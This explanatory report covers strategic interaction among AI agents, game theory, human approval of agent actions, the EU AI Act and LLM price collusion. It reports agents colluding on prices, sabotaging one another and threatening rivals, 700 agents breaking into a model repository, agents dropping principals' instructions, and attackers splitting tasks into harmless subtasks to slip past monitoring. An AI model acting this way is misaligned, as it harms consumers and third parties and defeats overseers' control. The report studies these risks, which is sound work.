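# Strategic interaction between AI agents, and whether human approval is an adequate safeguard

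## Agents, games and human approval: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by acting, observing what happened and acting again. Many current agents run on large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and people use them to write software, answer customers, compare products and make bookings. As their use spreads, agents edit the same files, compete in the same markets or negotiate with one another, so what each achieves depends partly on what the others do. The usual safeguard against an agent's mistakes is a person who approves its actions or can stop them. Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about whether that is enough once agents interact. Their disagreement draws on two older subjects, game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices) and the study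 of how people supervise automated machinery.

### How an agent works, and where approval comes in

A language model on its own takes in text and puts out text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, describes the software that has to surround the model before it counts as an agent. The main piece is the harness, which runs the model in a loop. The model produces a plan for the next step, and the harness turns that plan into an action, such as running a command or sending a message, then feeds the result back to the model as new input. Further software, the scaffold, gives the model tools, memory and access to outside services. "Plan" here means only that the output looks like what a person would write when planning; the study does not claim that the model understands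 or intends anything.

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests. The model outputs a command to run the test, and the harness runs it and returns the error message. The model then outputs a change to one file. The harness makes the change and runs the test again. If the test still fails, the harness returns the new error message and the model outputs a different change. Nobody specified these steps in advance. People want agents because of this flexibility, but it also limits what anyone can check beforehand. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that nobody can list all the action sequences and failures of a system designed to work without step-by-step instructions. They conclude that somebody has to judge the agent's actions while it is running.

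When the model proposes an action that needs approval, the harness shows it to a person and carries it out only if they approve. If they refuse, the harness returns the refusal to the model as another observation, and the model proposes something else. Whoever configures the agent chooses which actions need approval. A common rule lets the agent read files freely but makes it ask before it deletes anything or spends money. Each approval therefore covers one action or one batch of actions by one agent, which acts for one principal (the person or organisation it works for).

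### Where agents already meet

Reid and colleagues consider two agents connected if one can affect what the other does or knows. Two agents that share a folder can therefore be connected without exchanging messages.

They sort these meetings into three settings, according to how much common governance binds the agents. Inside one firm, a single organisation controls every agent. Coding tools already divide a task among several worker agents, and assistants that serve different employees meet through shared documents, calendars and code. But when Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they had not yet seen one deliberately connect agents across several business functions. Between firms, agents meet under rules that all the firms have accepted. Contributors to OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, use coding agents to write much of its shared code, and major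 retailers run pricing systems that respond to competitors' live prices many times a day under the rules of Amazon's marketplace. The agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, however, still deal with humans on the other side. On the open internet, no common authority governs the parties. Consumers' agents check in to flights and deal with customer-service systems, and since January 2026 some Australian cardholders have been able to authorise an agent to make purchases through Mastercard. Agents also increasingly use tools that other agents wrote. On MCP servers, which offer software tools for agents to call, the UK's AI Security Institute found that signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

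How far an approver's authority extends depends on the setting. A firm that owns every agent can put an approval step in each of them and read all the logs. When the agents belong to different firms, each firm can do this only for its own, and once an agent has placed an order or handed over data, its owner cannot undo that alone. On the open internet, a firm may not know whether the other party is an agent.

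### A game played once

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, analyse groups of LLM agents using the standard elements of a game: the players, the strategies open to each, the payoff each receives from every combination of strategies, and the information each has when it chooses. A game is cooperative if the players' payoffs rise and fall together, and competitive if their objectives conflict. Hao and colleagues think most realistic cases mix the two.

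A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Play can settle at an equilibrium even if every player would prefer a different outcome.

The standard demonstration is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two banks have agents that trade records of known fraud. Each agent can send a full record, which helps the other bank but reveals something about the sending bank's customers, or a stripped one, which reveals little and helps little. Both agents send at the same time. The first number in each cell is bank A's payoff and the second is bank B's.

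| | B sends a full record | B sends a stripped record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A sends a full record | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A sends a stripped record | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B sends a full record, A gets 3 for sending a full record and 5 for sending a stripped one. If B sends a stripped record, A gets 0 for a full record and 1 for a stripped one. A therefore does better with a stripped record whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both send stripped records and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by sending full records. Sending a full record is usually called "cooperating" and sending a stripped one "defecting". Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium. A bank that switched to cooperating alone would drop from 1 to 0. Better information would not help, since each bank needs to know only its own payoffs to see that defecting is better for it. A promise to cooperate would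 not help either, unless something enforced it.

Any four payoffs will produce this result if a player gets the most from defecting alone, less from mutual cooperation, less still from mutual defection, and the least from cooperating alone.

### The same game, repeated

The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The players did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, commented on a draft of the report that the experiment did not show what would be rational in a single round, because players in a long series can respond to each other's moves in later rounds. He also described the strategy now known as grim trigger, which cooperates until the other side defects and then defects forever. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's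 Dilemma* (1997) covers both the history and the strategy.

How much must the players care about the future for this threat to work? Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one. A payoff two rounds away then counts δ² as much as one today, and so on. If both banks follow grim trigger and neither defects, each expects

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

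A bank that defects now collects 5 once. After that the other side punishes it for good, and it gets 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good as defection when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what a player gains by defecting once, and the denominator is the gap between the payoff from defecting once and the payoff under punishment. With δ at 0.9, lasting cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14. With δ at 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and defection about 5.4, so cooperation breaks down. Waiting a few rounds before defecting changes nothing, because the comparison is the same in every round. The threat of punishment is also credible, because once both sides are defecting, neither gains by being the only one to stop.

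Delta (δ) can also stand for the probability that the two parties will meet again, and the mathematics hardly changes. A bank that deals daily with the same partner has a high δ, while an agent that buys once from a stranger has one near zero. In theory, cooperation also depends on there being no known last round. If both sides know that round 100 is the last, it is an ordinary one-off dilemma and both defect. Nothing done in round 99 can change that, so both defect in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people behave in long games of fixed length much as they do in open-ended ones, except in the final few rounds.

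The condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Constant defection by both sides is still an equilibrium at any value of δ, and there are equilibria with every level of cooperation in between. Mistakes can also disrupt cooperation. Under grim trigger, a single accidental defection ends it permanently. Tit for tat, a milder strategy, copies the other side's last move, but two players who use it and make occasional mistakes fall into long runs of alternating retaliation. With these payoffs, they average 2.25 a round over a long game, compared with 3 if they made no errors.

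Applying these ideas to LLM agents takes care because the agents do not come with a table of payoffs. Their possible moves are pieces of text, so the set of strategies is practically unlimited. Hao and colleagues also describe a model of LLM reasoning in which play can settle at points other than the classical Nash equilibria. Experiments are needed to find out what particular agents do, since the threshold of 0.5 describes only what the incentives would support.

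### Cooperation for whom?

The same table describes two sellers if the full record becomes a high price and the stripped record becomes a price cut. Each seller would like to undercut the other once and take its customers, but both do worse if they go on cutting. The calculation is unchanged, so with a δ of at least 0.5 the two can keep prices high indefinitely by threatening a price war. This is a cartel, and economists call it tacit collusion if it arises without explicit agreement. Price setting by two rival firms is a textbook example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

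The customers pay for this cooperation, but they are not players in the game, so the table does not show their losses. In game theory, "cooperate" means only that the players do what is good for each other. The public benefits from less fraud when the banks in the earlier example cooperate, but pays higher prices when the sellers do. Whether it is good that agents cooperate well therefore depends on how their cooperation affects people outside the game. A principal may have little reason to object to cooperation that harms others, since its own agent is doing well.

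### Testing one agent and testing several

A single-model test evaluates one model or agent with no other adaptive agent present. It can measure whether the agent answers correctly, finishes a programming task or refuses a dangerous request. A group test lets several agents respond to one another and measures the joint outcome.

Grim trigger shows how testing agents together can reveal a failure that testing one agent with a scripted partner misses. An agent that follows grim trigger cooperates in every round with a partner scripted to always cooperate, and earns 3 each time. But if it is paired with a copy of itself and one of them defects once by mistake, within two rounds both are defecting permanently and earning 1 a round. The agent's strategy is the same in both tests, but the first doesn't show how it responds to a defection because the scripted partner never defects.

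Reid and colleagues point out that individually safe agents do not necessarily make a safe system. They recommend testing the agents together in a closed environment, configured as they will be in use, and running them for many rounds because failures of the combined system often take time to develop. They advise testers to start with few agents and few permitted actions, and to add more as they gain confidence. Testers should also deliberately introduce faults, such as a corrupted message or an unavailable agent, and watch whether the rest of the system contains or amplifies them.

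Testing agents in groups takes a lot of resources. Ten agents with only ten possible states each have ten billion joint states. The same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so testers have to repeat each run, and the agents adapt to one another during the test. Existing group tests are therefore heavily simplified, and Reid and colleagues see a wide gap between what these tests measure and what happens when agents are in use. A company also cannot faithfully simulate a competitor's agent without seeing its design, so a realistic test of agents from different companies requires those companies to bring their agents to a shared test environment.

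### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Testing before release misses some problems, and people are supposed to catch them during operation. Mitchell and colleagues define human oversight as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. The European Union's AI Act makes such oversight a legal requirement. In practice, much depends on where in the process the person is involved.

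With a human in the loop, an action waits until a person approves it. An email assistant that drafts a reply and leaves the user to press "send" works this way. With a human on the loop, the system acts without waiting while a person watches and can step in, like a driver who keeps an eye on the road while the car holds its own speed and lane. With the human out of the loop, nobody is in a position to intervene before the action takes effect. Online advertising is an everyday case: programs bid against one another for advertising space in auctions that finish in milliseconds, and the advertiser can set a budget beforehand and read the results afterwards. (These bidding programs were not yet LLM agents in mid-2026.)

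If the person does nothing, an agent with a human in the loop stops and waits, while an agent with a human on the loop carries on. The first arrangement is therefore safer in principle, but it is slower and gives a busy reviewer a reason to click "approve" just to keep the work moving. Many deployments combine the two, letting the agent take cheap, reversible actions without asking but requiring it to wait for approval before expensive or irreversible ones.

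People also expect several different things of a "human in the loop". Mitchell and colleagues trace one expectation to aviation, where the operator is there to prevent accidents, and another to the debate over autonomous weapons, where a person must authorise grave actions. A third comes from machine learning, where people's responses are used for further training. The user of an agent is expected to fill all three roles, usually while trying to finish a job as well.

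Automation researchers also use "out of the loop" to describe a person who has lost track of what is happening. Operators who switch from doing a task to watching a machine do it gradually lose their understanding of the situation, and with it their ability to take over. A reviewer can therefore be out of the loop in this sense even when every action needs their approval.

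## The main views on human approval

Almost everyone in this debate wants humans to keep some authority over agents, but they disagree about what a person who approves actions one at a time can achieve when many agents affect one another. European legislators and many developers treat human oversight as necessary and, for important actions, workable. Others think approval fails as companies now design it but could work if designed better. A third group would put the main safeguard in the rules that govern how agents interact, and a fourth would ban large groups of agents. Sceptics doubt that the laboratory games behind much of the worry are strong evidence of how deployed agents behave.

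### What European law requires

The fullest official statement in favour of human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers the AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, providers must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge of oversight must be able to:

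- understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

Nothing on this list requires anyone to approve each action, so a deployer could in principle provide all five abilities with a human on the loop. Article 14 requires a human in the loop only for the remote identification of people by their faces or other bodily features. There the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where legislators consider it disproportionate.

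The article requires oversight to address "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines to include unintended uses that result from interaction with other AI systems. A provider therefore has to consider what other companies' agents might lead its system to do. But the overseer has power over only that one system, and higher prices fit poorly into a list of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

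Article 14 will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, legislators postponed both dates in 2026 partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, so engineers still had no harmonised standard for human oversight.

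Many agents will also fall outside the article's scope. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists high-risk uses such as exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring, robot-assisted surgery and safety components in transport. An agent that sets a shop's prices or edits shared code is not high-risk for that reason alone. For such agents, much depends on what developers advise and build.

Developers mostly advise human control. Anthropic's April 2026 guidance, *Trustworthy agents in practice*, relies on the user to give instructions at the start and on the agent to check back later, according to Mitchell and colleagues. Salesforce and Amazon's cloud business also set out roles for a human in the loop, and coding agents ask for permission as they work. But developers have begun to offer ways to bypass these permission requests. In 2026, Anthropic introduced an "auto mode" for its coding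 agent, which it presented as a safer way to skip permissions.

### Why ask a person at all

The simplest argument for human approval is that some agent actions are irreversible. Agents can delete files, make private data public or carry out unauthorised payments. Mitchell and colleagues point out that reviewing outputs afterwards does not reliably catch such errors. Even when a review does catch an unauthorised payment, the money may be gone. Testing beforehand cannot cover every sequence of actions, so the remaining chance to stop a harmful action is just before it takes effect.

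A rough calculation shows which actions are worth a person's time. Let p be the probability that a proposed action is harmful, H the cost of the harm, q the probability that the reviewer spots the problem and refuses, and c the cost of asking, including the delay. Approval is worth having when

p × q × H > c.

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a customer database. There is a one in a thousand chance that this is a mistake, which would cost the firm £500,000, and a human reviewer would catch four in five such mistakes. Asking for approval then saves £400 on average and costs perhaps £5. If the firm could restore the database from a backup for £100, asking would save only 8 pence on average, and the firm would be better off letting the agent proceed. This is the reasoning behind the common rule that agents need approval only for costly or irreversible actions.

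The calculation holds only if the reviewer is reasonably good at spotting harm and the harm comes from the action under review itself. Most objections to approval are to one of these two assumptions.

Approval also helps when an instruction leaves things out. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, gives the example "buy me new shoes". The user has a size and a budget in mind and cares about other things besides shoes, but an agent may follow the words literally. A quick question before the purchase settles the matter, because the user knows the answer and the agent can only guess.

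Agents can also settle a conflict among themselves without consulting their principals. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three agents each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different language. In several runs with the model Mythos 5, the agents settled the conflict peacefully with a performance contest, and the losers gave up their instructions. If these had been real assignments for three principals, two of them would have lost what they asked for without having a say.

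Finally, approval makes somebody answerable. When a named person authorises a payment, the firm and its customers know who made the decision and could have refused. Consulting firms recommend human oversight throughout a process partly for this reason, and the demand that a person authorise the use of a weapon has a similar basis. The argument works only if the approver could assess the action. Otherwise they take the blame without having had control, and Mitchell and colleagues fear that this will increasingly happen to users of agents.

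### Reviewers who lose the ability to review

Mitchell and colleagues agree that agents need human oversight while they run, but they criticize how companies provide it. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Samir Passi works at the research institute Data & Society. They say users are told in guidelines and interfaces to review, audit and double-check, but developers give them almost nothing that would help them do it.

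Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an "irony of automation" that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. They cite research on fading attention, automation bias and lost skills to argue that the same thing is happening to people who use AI agents.

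Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential loop that could make matters worse over time, though it remains a hypothesis. Developers commonly train language models on people's judgements of their output, and they evaluate agents partly by how often users reject what the agents do. A tired reviewer will approve a vague but fluent plan that an alert one would reject. If developers count every approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, even if no developer intends this. Reviewers then have less information to judge by and approve even more readily, so q in the calculation above would fall with each round of training.

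Mitchell and colleagues don't think people will adapt to approving agents' actions in the way they learned to judge search results. A search engine returns a document for the user to assess, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise one step of a plan already under way, and keeping track of the plan takes far more effort. The researchers also doubt that users will have time to adapt, because agents' capabilities are changing so quickly.

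Some people argue that better logs and explanations will make human approval an adequate safeguard. Critics of relying on approval partly agree, but they point out that someone still has to read the explanations, that a wrong explanation can increase trust in a wrong action, and that no interface can relieve a reviewer's fatigue. Others hope that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. The critics reply that developers align models partly by training them on human preferences, and people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when those answers make them less critical.

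They therefore want developers and employers to redesign the work, for example by adding pauses before important decisions, planting errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention, and limiting how long anyone reviews. It is less clear how much this would help with groups of agents. Mitchell and colleagues treat interaction between agents mainly as a further source of complexity, as when one agent fails to pass on information that another needs. Most of their proposals would make a reviewer more likely to notice a bad action, but would help much less when every action looks acceptable and the harm comes from the combination.

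### Rules for the places where agents meet

Researchers who want to put the main safeguard in the agents' surroundings start from harm of that kind. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear over the radio that there are whales ahead. Ninety turn back and catch nothing, while the other ten carry on and return with a catch, so the ninety have less reason to turn back next time. Bariach and Law argue that AI agents will soon face the same predicament, with no authority overseeing them, no fines and no reputations.

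Every boat in this story already has a person in charge, and most of them decide well. Having a human approve each AI agent's actions could lead to the same result, with careful approvers refusing and less careful ones getting the business. A fine for hunting near whales would change what is profitable for all hundred captains at once.

Bariach and Law use the term "unruly swarms" for populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that remains unpredictable even when each agent is individually aligned. They expect such swarms because a collection of well-aligned agents is not necessarily a well-aligned collective, and because no open environment will contain only well-aligned agents. They still consider training safe agents essential, but they want equal investment in the conditions and incentives under which agents interact.

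Anthropic came to a similar view after experiments in which its own models colluded on prices, sabotaged one another's work and flooded a shared system with requests. The researchers concluded that neither greater intelligence nor the alignment of each agent produces good coordination by itself. They reason from human institutions such as courts, which discount the testimony of interested parties, and business, where people who lie risk their reputations. These institutions change what people can gain by deceiving others, though they don't make anyone a better judge of truth. Agents have no equivalent so far, since nobody keeps track of how they behaved in earlier dealings and an agent that is cheated has nowhere to complain. Anthropic therefore calls for environments that put social pressure on agents, and for computing systems designed for actors that can copy and improve themselves.

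The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems, made this case earlier, in February 2025, when its research director Lewis Hammond summarised a long study of the risks in *New Report*. Hammond and colleagues distinguished miscoordination, where agents share a goal but fail to cooperate, from conflict, where their goals differ, and collusion, where they cooperate when they should not. They asked developers to evaluate agents together and argued that governing them would need many stakeholders, since no single company controls the result.

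Eighteen months later, Anderson, the foundation's research strategist, used real cases to argue in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of agents often lacks safety properties that each of its members has. One case is a spying campaign by a hacking group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The hackers had Anthropic's model Claude break the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and passed these to other Claude agents, which carried them out. Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the attack from the subtasks. A person approving each subtask separately could easily have made the same mistake.

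*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) argues that in large groups of agents, the authority of a person nominally in the loop is "delayed, indirect, and partial". Its alternative, Institutional AI, builds rules and checks into the system itself. Agents assess whether others comply with the rules, and those that comply gain influence. Different agents make rules, interpret them and carry out tasks, so that no single agent controls everything. Bisconti and colleagues warn that supervising agents may share the faults of the agents they supervise, or even collude with one another. They intend the scheme to extend human supervision, not replace it.

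The follow-up paper, *Institutional AI* (2026), puts the rules in a public "governance graph" rather than in the agents. The graph records the states an agent can be in, such as compliant or under sanction, and what moves it between them. Separate software monitors the agents, applies the sanctions and logs each event, and human overseers can inspect the log. A companion paper with the same main title and year uses a simulated market to compare this arrangement with having no rules and with writing a ban into the agents' prompts.

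Rules also address accountability in a way that approval does not. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects that people will see only the outcomes of most exchanges between agents, and asks whether someone harmed by such an outcome can reach anybody with the authority to put it right. If the harm came from dealings between many firms' agents, no single approver has that authority.

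But somebody has to make the rules and enforce them on everyone, which is easiest inside one firm and hardest on the open internet. Baronchelli thinks the likely result is a few platforms that each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms.

### Fewer agents

Tom Davenport, who writes about how businesses use AI, draws a harsher conclusion and would outlaw large swarms of agents. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, does not oppose agents in general, and co-wrote a book about them, but argues that they need a human in the loop to behave well. Davenport thinks this is possible only with a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten", because neither one person nor a team could keep track of everything a larger group does.

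The best-known incident on Davenport's list involved 1,200 OpenAI agents in a training exercise. OpenAI meant them to work separately, but they exchanged 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face's model repository. Davenport also mentions the roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI could not rule out that the agents had used the data of a human researcher who was close to a solution.

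Arithmetic supports the worry about the number of agents, because n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might influence each other. Ten agents form 45 pairs, 1,200 form 719,400, and 10,000 form almost 50 million. Most of these pairs may never interact, but a person watching the group does not know in advance which ones will.

Davenport finds further support in a Google DeepMind paper that draws on Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who studied how people govern shared resources. The paper argues that ease of monitoring is the most important factor in whether common governance can work. Its hope is that agents will monitor one another, though it acknowledges that how to achieve this is an unsolved problem. Davenport thinks that people have to do the monitoring, and that the number of agents must therefore be reduced to what people can follow.

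The figure of ten is a guess, and how many agents one person can follow must depend on what the agents are doing. Ten agents that summarise documents are easier to supervise than three that move money. A cap would also not prevent some group effects. In Anthropic's pricing experiments, three to eight agents were enough for collusion, and in a real market each agent could belong to a different firm that is well within the limit.

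A ban would have drawbacks too. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and had them look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They found 266, while agents that worked separately found 21. The comparison favors the group, which produced about four times as much text and could search anywhere in the projects. Within the core code, where the separate agents had to look, the two methods found about the same number of flaws for a given amount of text. But only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so each method found flaws that the other missed.

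### Doubts about the laboratory evidence

Much of the case against relying on approval comes from simulations, which need to be interpreted with care. An experimenter who tells several agents to maximise profit has already supplied most of the motive for collusion, whereas a real firm's instructions might also mention competition law or keeping customers. Language models also learn from textbooks, many of which cover the prisoner's dilemma and price competition between a few sellers, so a model playing these games may be reproducing a well-known exercise. Finally, simulated firms don't risk real fines or a permanent loss of customers.

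Researchers who study groups of agents concede much of this. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to behave less uniformly than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and will not all be versions of Claude. Bisconti and colleagues call their classification of group risks preliminary and leave testing it to later work. In early 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledged that most of the dynamics it warned about had not yet emerged.

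Training can matter as much as interaction in how agents behave as a group. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated competition between businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. According to Anderson, Anthropic traced this to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents. When the company left that training out of its model Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared, so a developer could remove this particular group failure by changing one model.

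Some sceptics apply the same reasoning to the Hugging Face attack. In the forum discussion *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us*, one participant argues that the attack happened because each agent prioritised its goal over obeying the law or avoiding damage, and not because of any group dynamic. If that is right, the remedy is to align each agent better, and new institutions for groups are less urgent.

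Anderson gives evidence on the other side, reporting that some agents cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue and that some used attack methods others had posted. Anderson also grants that the agents probably found the message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers' example may have served as an excuse. The incident is therefore stronger evidence that the group made its members more capable than that it corrupted them. It also did not test human oversight, because OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models with weakened refusals.

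The objection about familiar games does not apply to every experiment. The fight over three programming languages is not in any textbook, and Anthropic modelled that experiment on something its staff had seen in real use. Prompts also don't always change the result. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, it made little difference whether the instructions loosely told them to form teams, gave them fixed roles or set up a hierarchy under a "CEO". That experiment tested teamwork, though, so it does not show that instructions would have as little effect on price-setting agents.

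Mitchell and colleagues' criticism of human approval applies to a person who supervises a single agent, so doubts about group effects would not weaken it.

### Where the views part

These views overlap a fair amount. Bisconti and colleagues want to keep human supervision, and Davenport would give up large swarms to preserve it. Bariach and Law accept that safer individual agents make the whole environment safer. The European legislators who addressed automation bias in Article 14 evidently knew that a person's presence does not guarantee good judgement. The views differ on six points.

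1. **Are the group effects real?** Anthropic and the Cooperative AI Foundation expect groups of agents to fix prices, fight, overload shared resources and make the same mistakes together. Sceptics attribute much of this to artificial experiments or to faults in the individual agents.
2. **Can a reviewer see the harm?** Approval assumes that something in the proposed action gives the harm away. The hackers in Anderson's example succeeded by making sure that nothing did.
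3. **Can a reviewer act in time?** Article 14 presupposes a person who can intervene while the system runs. Anthropic doubts that institutions built around human speed will be adequate, and Davenport thinks people can keep up only with very small groups.
4. **Do people judge well when they have the time?** Mitchell and colleagues think that present designs make people worse at it and that better ones could reverse this.
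5. **Can anyone stop a group of agents?** A "stop" button halts one system. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents can each be corrigible, meaning willing to let a human correct them or switch them off, and still be incorrigible as a group.
6. **Do other safeguards work better?** Bariach and Law and the *Institutional AI* researchers would rely more on shared rules and incentives. Those rules have to change what agents do, and someone needs the power to enforce them on agents with different owners.

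## Do agents that behave well alone fix prices together?

Price fixing is easier to measure than most group effects, because economists can calculate what competing sellers would charge and compare that with what agents charge.

### Why sellers can hold a high price

Suppose three sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 10 a unit. Every round, 90 buyers each take one unit from the cheapest seller, as long as the price is no higher than 20. If prices tie, the buyers split evenly. When all three sellers charge 20, each sells 30 units and earns 300. If one charges 19.99 instead, it sells all 90 units and earns just under 900, while the others earn nothing. If they compete for only one round, some seller has a reason to undercut any price well above 10, so the price falls to about 10 and nobody makes a profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

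Repetition changes the calculation, as it did for the two banks with their fraud records. Suppose the other sellers respond to any undercutting by charging 10 from then on. The seller that undercuts collects almost 900 once and nothing afterwards. A seller that keeps to 20 earns 300 every round, which is worth 300 / (1 − δ), where δ is the weight it gives to the next round. The joint price therefore holds if

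300 / (1 − δ) ≥ 900, and so δ ≥ 2/3.

With n sellers the threshold is 1 − 1/n. Two sellers need a δ of 1/2 and eight need 7/8, so a joint price is harder to sustain with more sellers. But software can change prices very often, which brings δ close to 1. If a firm values profit a year from now at 10% less than profit today, and its agent sets a new price every hour, δ is above 0.9999, so impatience is unlikely to break the cartel. Coordination is the harder problem, because sellers who cannot talk have to arrive at the same high price, and each has to expect the others to respond if it cuts its price.

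The usual measure of how far sellers get is a profit index:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The index is 0 if the sellers earn what they would under competition and 1 if they earn what they would if one owner controlled all the firms. In the example, competitive profit is 0 and monopoly profit is 300 per seller. At a price of 16, each seller earns 180, so the index is 0.6. The index can mislead when prices are higher than a monopolist would charge. If all three sellers charged 25, nobody would buy and the index would be 0, as under perfect competition. Researchers therefore need to look at prices as well.

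### From trial and error to language models

In 2020 the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello had two copies of a simple learning program compete in a simulated market. The program used Q-learning. It kept a score for each price it could charge in each situation, tried different prices, and adjusted the scores according to the profit that followed. The two copies sold slightly different products, so the one charging more still kept some of its customers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that with a unit cost of 1, competition in such a market leads to a price of about 1.47, while a monopolist would charge about 1.93.

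*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes two pricing programs that settled above the competitive price, although nobody had programmed them to cooperate and they could not communicate. When one program cut its price, the other cut too, and prices then climbed slowly back. Economists look for this sequence of punishment and recovery when they suspect a cartel.

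Other researchers questioned how much the result meant. Some showed that similar prices can arise when programs explore too little to discover that undercutting is profitable. Q-learning also needs a long and costly training period, and competitors can exploit a firm that uses it. It was therefore unclear whether real firms would ever let such programs set their prices.

Language models removed the training problem, since a firm can put one to work with a few sentences of instructions. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested LLM agents in the same kind of market. In the main experiment, two agents, originally running on GPT-4, each set prices for one firm over 300 rounds. After each round, an agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and it could leave itself notes for the next round. Its prompt contained an instruction,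 in everyday language, to maximise long-term profit. The prompt included no explanation of how demand worked, no suggestion of retaliation and no indication that the competitor was also software. The agents quickly reached prices and profits well above the competitive level.

Fish and colleagues then compared two prompts that differed only in the last few lines of their opening paragraph. One included a reminder to focus on long-term profit, and the other a note that a lower price could sell more units. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's. A manager could easily write either version without thinking about competitors.

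The agents' notes suggested a possible reason, since they put more emphasis on avoiding price wars under the first prompt. To test whether this affected prices, the researchers rewound a game to an earlier round and replaced the agent's reasoning with text from another game that advised against price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is stronger evidence than the notes alone, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its action. The agents also tended to respond to a competitor's low price with low prices of their own for several rounds, and this response gradually faded.

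These results held when Fish and colleagues made demand noisy or unequal, paired different kinds of pricing agents, or told the agents to discount the future. They also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

Anthropic tried the game with more sellers, which should make it harder to hold a joint price. Three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One agent wrote in round 1 that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still colluded, matching one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

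Undercutting is not rewarded when rivals match the lower price quickly. In the three-seller example, a seller that cuts its price to 19 and is alone at that price for one round earns 810. If the others match it before anyone buys, it keeps its 30 customers and earns 270, less than the 300 it earned before the cut. Anthropic did not publish the number of games or the price levels, so its results can't be placed on the profit index, and it is unclear whether eight agents colluded as reliably as three.

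### Would different models compete?

Anthropic's sellers all ran on versions of Claude, whereas competing firms may buy agents built on different models. This difference could prevent collusion, because sellers that don't communicate have to predict how the others will respond, which should be easier if they all follow the same decision rule.

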